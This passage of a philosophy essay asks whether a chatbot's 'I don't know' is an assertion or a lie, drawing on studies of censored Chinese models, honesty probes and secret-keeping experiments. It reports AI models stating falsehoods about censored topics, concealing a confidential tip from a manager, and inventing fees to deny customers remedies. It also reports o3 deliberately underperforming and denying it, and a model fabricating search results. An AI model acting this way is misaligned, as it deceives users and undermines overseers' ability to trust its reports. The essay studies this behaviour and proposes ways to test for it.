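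Blaming the company may not settle who is responsible for what a chatbot says. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that treating chatbots as someone's proxies leaves a gap in responsibility, and that the chatbot itself is the best candidate to fill it. He thinks we must then either deny that chatbots speak or broaden our notion of responsibility.

When a model says "I don't know", the two parts of commitment seem to fall to different parties. If a user asks whether it is sure that it doesn't know, the model can defend the claim or give the name after all, which the company can't do for it in the conversation. But only the company can lose money or reputation if the claim was false. If one speaker has to bear both parts, the model falls short of asserting, but by less than Rehak supposes.

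### Moore's paradox and a speaker called Robin

G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. But the speaker claims that it is raining and then denies thinking so. "I don't know who wrote it; it was Jane Austen" has much the same fault. If a model treats its own replies as assertions, it should flag that sentence as faulty.

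Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise the original paradox. Eleven were open models with up to 36 billion parameters, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers told each model that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement and asked whether what she said made sense. Each of the 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", appeared with three endings: a harmless one ("but that's okay"), Moore's ("but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("but it isn't").

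Overall, the models accepted the harmless sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often, and the contradictions least often, which is also how people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentence didn't generally make it more acceptable, but changing what Robin was doing did. When she was reading "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose on average by 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and by 40 without it. The harmless sentences gained only 6 and 15 points. A model that had only memorised which strings of words are odd wouldn't show this difference.

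The researchers also asked what Robin would say in 12 situations, with "I don't know whether…" as one of four options. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave that option 89% of its total rating when Robin had no evidence and no opinion, and 2% when she had checked and believed what she saw. So even a small model can identify when *somebody else* should say "I don't know".

Zheng and colleagues doubt, however, that the models reach their verdicts by reasoning about Robin's state of mind. Several models answered that Robin would never utter Moore's sentence if she had good evidence for something she disbelieved. Yet when told that she had uttered it, the same models answered that she might be in that situation. The reasoning traces suggest that the models use a simpler method. In 70% of the traces for Moore's sentence without any context, the model stated a rule about assertion or named the paradox,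 and rejected the sentence on that basis. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces. No trace worked from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert.

The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. That is plausible for the answers that came with reasoning, although another language model sorted the reasoning traces, and Zheng and colleagues accept that a trace may not reflect how a model reached its answer. It is less clear for the answers without reasoning, because those models still ranked the sentences in the usual order with no room to write out a rule. Even if the models do recall a rule, so do philosophy students, and nobody concludes from this that the students' own assertions are empty.

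The larger limitation for our purposes is that every question was about Robin. A model might know what Robin can properly say without applying the same standard to itself. Zheng and colleagues also leave for later work the versions of the paradox that involve knowledge.

### "I don't know; it was Austen"

In a first-person version, researchers could choose a novel whose author the model reliably names, such as *Persuasion*, and insert an earlier reply into the conversation in which the model says "I don't know who wrote *Persuasion*. It was Jane Austen." The user would then ask for that answer as a single line for her notes. Researchers would check whether the model corrects the reply without being asked, and which half it drops. Asking the model whether the reply makes sense would be a mistake, because that would encourage it to repeat what it has read about Moore's paradox.

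The researchers should repeat this with a novel whose author the model can't name, again using a reply that claims ignorance and then gives Austen. A model that treats "I don't know" as filler would drop those words in both cases and keep the name. A model that can detect only the contradiction might do so both times, but it would have no particular reason to keep one half or the other. If the model keeps "Austen" for *Persuasion* and "I don't know" for the other book, its correction depends on what it can answer. Such a model should also leave "I don't know… Austen?" alone, because a hesitant guess needs no correction.

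We could attribute the same reply to Robin to see whether the model holds itself to the standard it applies to her. If it corrects her reply but not its own, it has learned a rule about speakers but doesn't treat itself as a speaker the rule covers.

The weakness is that researchers would have written the reply, so the model might treat it as text to edit for consistency. Cases that arise naturally would be better. Grok 3 came close in Ackerman's game, when it passed on the question about the video-game update and in the same reply gave the date it would have answered. Researchers could search for conversations in which a model says "I don't know" and then supplies the answer, and ask a neutral follow-up question. They would still need to compare questions the model can and can't answer, because training to sound consistent could also lead it to remove the contradiction.

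## Feigned ignorance in models trained to deny what they know

A false "I don't know" comes closest to lying when someone has trained or instructed a model to withhold the answer, because the falsehood then serves a purpose.

Suppose a government has banned a novel and a developer has trained its model not to discuss it. A user asks who wrote the book. "I can't discuss that book" would be an open and possibly honest refusal. "No such book exists" would be a false statement about the book. "I don't know who wrote it" would be feigned ignorance if the model believes it knows the author. After an open refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Feigned ignorance hides both the author's name and the fact that anyone is withholding it.

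García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, list "feigned ignorance/amnesia" as one of twelve kinds of refusal, separate from explicit refusal and from misinformation. Using a language model as a judge, they found that Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese model, tended to refuse on 92% of 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. That figure combines all twelve kinds. They gave the judge only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them, so it had little basis for distinguishing feigned ignorance from real ignorance.

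### What censored models say

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The advantage of these models is that nobody built the behaviour for an experiment. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They asked Qwen3-32B all 960 questions five times each and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 to test them. GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, supplied over 1,500 facts that a good set of answers would contain, which another model checked.

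The researchers then sampled ten replies to each of the 90 questions. A grader model marked which facts each reply stated, omitted or contradicted, and whether the reply was a refusal.

| Model | Share of facts stated | Replies that contradicted a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.8% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
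| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 43.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 43.8% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% |

The censored models mostly gave false information about the subject or left the facts out. None of the sample replies in the paper contains the words "I don't know", although many break off partway. The closest is a reply from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking about restrictions on Tibetan Buddhists, which described the model as "unable to provide specific information at this time". That could mean that it lacked the information or wasn't free to share it. Another sample, from Qwen3-32B, suggests ignorance without claiming it by calling the situation of a dissident's family complex and hard to describe in detail.

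Casademunt and colleagues don't count claims of ignorance separately, but their refusal figures limit how common a bare "I don't know" could be. The grader was told to count a reply as a refusal if it gave no information about the topic, which should include a bare "I don't know." Such replies can therefore make up at most 6% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 20% of MiniMax-M2.5's, and the true shares are probably much lower. This limit doesn't cover replies that gave some facts and falsely claimed not to know others.

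The researchers' method of choosing questions also made claims of ignorance harder to find. When they scored the original 960 questions, a false answer got close to 0, a refusal got 50, and a correct answer got close to 100. They kept the questions with the lowest scores, which were those that drew false statements. Questions to which Qwen3-32B always replied "I don't know" would probably have scored 50 and been dropped. The study is good evidence that censored models state falsehoods about matters they have information on, but it provides little evidence about how often they feign ignorance.

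### How much the censored models knew

Qwen3-32B answered some of the questions truthfully without special treatment. Casademunt and colleagues also got more facts from the models by changing how they asked the questions, or by training the models a little more to be honest about unrelated topics. After this training, the share of facts that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed over ten replies rose from 26% to 73%. The training data contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have had the information.

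But the 73% counts facts that the model revealed, not facts that it *knew* by the standard we used for the author of the novel. A fact counted as revealed if more of the ten replies stated it than contradicted it, so a single mention was enough if no reply contradicted it. Some facts were also easy to guess. Anyone told that a jailed dissident had won the Nobel Peace Prize might guess that the police were watching his wife.

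The printed samples show that a model can get the gist of an event right while getting details wrong. One question asks how the relatives of Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, were treated afterwards. Qwen3-32B often reported that his wife had faced surveillance or house arrest. It correctly named her as Liu Xia in several replies, but gave seven different wrong names in others. If a user had asked for her name and the model had replied "I don't know", the reply would not obviously have been false, even though censorship might well have produced it.

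Some of the successful methods seem to have worked without making the models fundamentally more honest. Ordinary chat examples also raised truthfulness, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that several methods impaired the models' ability to hide information. A habit trained into one familiar form of conversation might well weaken when that form changes, whereas a person protecting a secret wouldn't normally reveal it because the conversation had been about an unrelated topic such as cooking. This makes the behaviour look more like a trained routine than a deliberate plan, although distracted people do sometimes let a secret slip under cross-examination.

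### Judging a reply afterwards

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false replies. In one version, they told the model that another model had written the reply and asked whether it was "factually accurate, unbiased, and not evasive". In the other, they asked the model in the same conversation whether its last response contained any inaccurate or biased statements. The table shows how many replies of each kind the judge marked as bad.

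| Judge | Qwen3-32B: untruthful replies | Qwen3-32B: truthful replies | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful replies | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same censored model, told that another model wrote the reply | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same censored model, asked about its own last reply | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

The average of Qwen3-32B's accuracies on truthful and untruthful replies was 86% when it judged "another" model, close to the uncensored model's 92%. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking the gap was wider, 83% against 96%. So a model that has just denied something can often identify the denial as a bad answer.

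A model's judgment that its own earlier reply was false is weaker evidence of lying than it looks, because the model reads the reply as new text and computes a fresh verdict. This shows that the model had the information needed to judge the reply, but not that it had reached the same verdict while writing. Similarly, a press officer may recite a statement without thinking and realize that it is false only when she rereads it. She already had the information she needed to realize this, but she didn't believe the statement was false when she recited it.

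The wording of the test adds another doubt, because a model could mark a reply as biased or evasive for sounding like a government statement, without knowing which facts the reply gets wrong. The researchers' label "untruthful" could also apply to replies that left out most of the facts but contradicted none of them.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking marked 95.5% of the untruthful replies as bad when they were presented as another model's, but acknowledged only 20.5% when asked directly about its own. The direct question covered inaccurate or biased statements, not evasion, so a model could correctly answer "no" after an evasive reply. The model also answered "yes" more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones, which would be strange for a careful liar. The gap between the two figures may therefore not show a model lying to protect itself.

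To test for a false "I don't know", researchers would have to change the question and ask the model whether *it* had known the answer, then compare its replies on questions it can and can't answer. A judge that believes another model wrote "I don't know who led the protest" can't tell from its own knowledge whether that model knew. Since the judge must also mark evasive replies as bad, it might mark down every claim of ignorance, true or false.

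Probes give evidence from closer to the moment of the reply. Casademunt and colleagues trained probes on pairs in which the model gave the same true statement, once after being told to be accurate and once after being told to be inaccurate. On the censored replies, the probes averaged 71% accuracy for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true.

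The same probes did poorly on TruthfulQA, a general test of common misconceptions. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, they rated the wrong one as more deceptive only 61% and 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. This suggests that they were detecting something narrower than falsehood, perhaps something like the state a model is in when a prompt tells it to be inaccurate. If that state was present during the censored replies, it would be better evidence of pretence than any judgement made afterwards. But the probe for Qwen3-32B also flagged 43% of that model's truthful replies, so it can't establish whether a particular reply was a pretence.

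### Topic, audience and incentive

A stronger case for feigned ignorance would start by showing that the model's denials depend on the topic, not on how hard the question is. Suppose the model responds "I don't know" when asked who wrote the banned novel, but can name who wrote equally obscure permitted novels. General caution about obscure books would then not explain the denial.

*Seamless Deception* (2026) produced this pattern on purpose by training or prompting three small models to conceal what they knew about a single topic, such as athletes, cities or wars. It then built classifiers to detect the concealment and tested them on unseen models and topics. The classifiers missed most cases of prompted concealment, so an auditor can't assume that a false denial will sound suspicious.

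Dingeto's lie-detector test may work better because it doesn't rely on the wording of the reply. But Dingeto vouches for the test only on models that haven't been trained to evade it, and a developer who trains a model to deny knowledge might also train it to evade the test.

Even if a model said "I don't know" only when a particular topic came up, and did so every time, that wouldn't prove it was pretending, because the phrase could be a stock response to the topic. Stronger evidence would be a denial that depended on whether the listener already knew the answer, since hiding an answer makes sense only if the listener doesn't have it.

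*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tested this with a model in the role of Alpha, a trader. Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger, trades on it, and later has to answer, "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?" The tip is still in the model's context, so the model certainly has the information. In one version, Alpha's manager Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the trade, while in the other she has already seen the tip. The researchers kept the reward the same for either answer.

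On average, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger when Amy didn't already know, and Qwen's was 13 points stronger. The effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

A speaker who wanted to hide the secret from Amy should do so however she phrases the question. The effect collapsed under negative framing, which suggests that part of it was about the words "yes" and "no" rather than the secret. The models' preference may also have been so strong or so weak under negative framing that Amy's knowledge could hardly change it. The answer "No" is also slightly different from "I don't know", because it denies having received information rather than having an answer. Still, it is a false statement about the speaker's own information, and under at least one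 framing it depended on whether the listener could be misled.

Conflicting incentives can also lead models to make false claims. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first checks that an AI agent knows a customer is entitled to a remedy, then counts the agent's false claims. The overall rate was 21.9% in one condition and 63.3% in another, compared with at most 2.1% in an honest control condition for the models reported. Some of the false claims were about invented fees or deadlines, which the initial check didn't cover. The rates fall to 14.7% and 52.1% if we count only rounds in which the agent never disclosed the remedy.

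Those were false claims about the customer's situation, but researchers could use the same design to test claims of ignorance. They could check that an agent knows the customer qualifies, give it a reason not to pay, and count how often it says "I'm afraid I don't know whether you qualify". They could also vary whether the customer already has the policy in front of her. If the agent claimed ignorance mainly when paying would cost its employer money and the customer couldn't check, neither the difficulty of the question nor a habit of saying "I don't know" would explain the pattern well.

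### Reasoning that plans a denial

The clearest sign of feigned ignorance would be a reasoning trace like the one imagined earlier, in which the model named Eliot and planned to say "I don't know". One sample from Casademunt and colleagues partly resembles this. Asked about Liu Xiaobo's relatives, Qwen3-32B wrote out what looks like reasoning. It called the question sensitive, considered whether the user meant to smear China, and concluded that discussing details of individuals wasn't appropriate. The sample includes a reason for withholding the facts, but it doesn't state them first, and it contains no plan to claim ignorance.

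Casademunt and colleagues also cite a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Qiu and colleagues, which found that the model's reasoning on sensitive topics contained material that it suppressed or rewrote in the final answer. This is closer to withholding knowledge, and would be feigned ignorance only if the model also denied having the material in its final answer.

The best-known incidents from Western developers also fall short as examples of feigned ignorance, because the models claimed too much. According to Casademunt and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an early version that made up search results it knew the user couldn't verify. They also mention that OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't done.

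*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites a case closer to a denial of knowledge. In a fictional safety evaluation, o3 deliberately underperformed and denied it when asked. To underperform on purpose, a model has to treat certain answers as ones to avoid, which is some evidence that it believes it has them. But o3 denied its conduct rather than its knowledge. If it had deliberately failed a question and explained the failure by saying it didn't know the answer, that would be a very good candidate for feigned ignorance.

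Cywiński and colleagues also trained models to keep secrets. Each model learned to use a fact, such as a secret word, without stating it. This addresses a weakness of probes, since the fact demonstrably affects what the model does. A model that avoids a word in conversation while denying that it knows the word treats that word as something to protect. But the researchers trained the model to be secretive, which raises the question of whether the deception is the model's or theirs.

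### Who lies when a developer trains the denial?

Nora works for a publisher that is about to release an anonymous novel. She typed the contract, so she knows who wrote it, but her boss tells her to say she doesn't. When a journalist calls and asks, she says "I don't know". She doesn't care whether he believes her. She wants to keep her job, and her answer shows her loyalty either way.

Nora seems to lie, although only her boss has a motive to deceive. Cases like this count against the requirement that a liar must intend to deceive, because someone who lies on another person's behalf needn't share that person's aim. A defender of the requirement could reply that Nora adopts her boss's aim as part of the job, much as a hired removal man intends to move a piano without caring where it goes.

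On the first view, a model that says "I don't know" because its developer wants the answer hidden could lie without any motive of its own. But Nora does more than obey. She believes she knows the author's name, and she understands that her words deny it. If her boss had instead given her a Hungarian sentence to read out, and she didn't know it meant "I don't know who wrote the book", she would have deceived the journalist only as a loudspeaker might, and the boss would be to blame.

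A model trained to deny knowledge probably falls somewhere between the two Noras. Even small models can tell when a character such as Robin ought to say "I don't know", so the model isn't like someone reading out foreign words. But we lack evidence that it takes itself to know the answer when it denies knowing it. If it doesn't, it lacks the part of Nora's understanding that made her answer a lie.

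The comparison with Nora also fits instructions better than training. If a prompt tells a model to say that it doesn't know the author, the model has both the order and the question, as Nora does. Training may produce the same answer without leaving any order for the model to follow. A better comparison for training would be a woman whose parents punished her so often for mentioning a disgraced uncle that, years later, she says "I don't know" whenever anyone brings him up. She might be lying, or she might have stopped asking herself whether she knows.

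The developer may not be lying either, because the developer doesn't say anything to the user. But people can deceive without lying. A host who sets the clock back so that his guest will miss her train makes no false statement, but he is still responsible for what she comes to believe. A developer who deliberately trains a model to make false claims of ignorance is in the same position. A developer who only rewarded bland replies on a sensitive topic, and never checked what the model learned to say, was careless, because false claims of ignorance are an easily foreseen result.

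### Refusing without denying

A developer with a legitimate reason to withhold information can train the model to say "I can't discuss that". One objection is that if the model refuses only when it knows the answer, and otherwise says "I don't know", each refusal confirms that it has the answer. A user could learn a good deal about who wrote an anonymous novel by asking about different people and noting which names draw a refusal.

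The developer can solve this by having the model refuse every question on the topic, including those it couldn't answer. Nora could do the same by telling every caller that she doesn't discuss authors who wish to remain anonymous, even when the caller asks about a book whose author she has never heard of. The journalist would then learn nothing from her refusal, and she wouldn't have to claim that she didn't know.

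A general refusal still reveals that the topic is off limits. A developer who wants to hide even that will find "I don't know" more useful, but hiding it is also what makes the answer worse for the user. When a model that answers nearly everything else says "I don't know", the user may conclude that there is little to find, rather than going to a library as they might after hearing "I can't discuss that".

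The exception is when the user knows about the pretence, as Paley's callers do. If she asks a model to think of a secret word and bluff while she tries to guess it, the model doesn't lie by saying "I don't know the word", because bluffing is part of the game.
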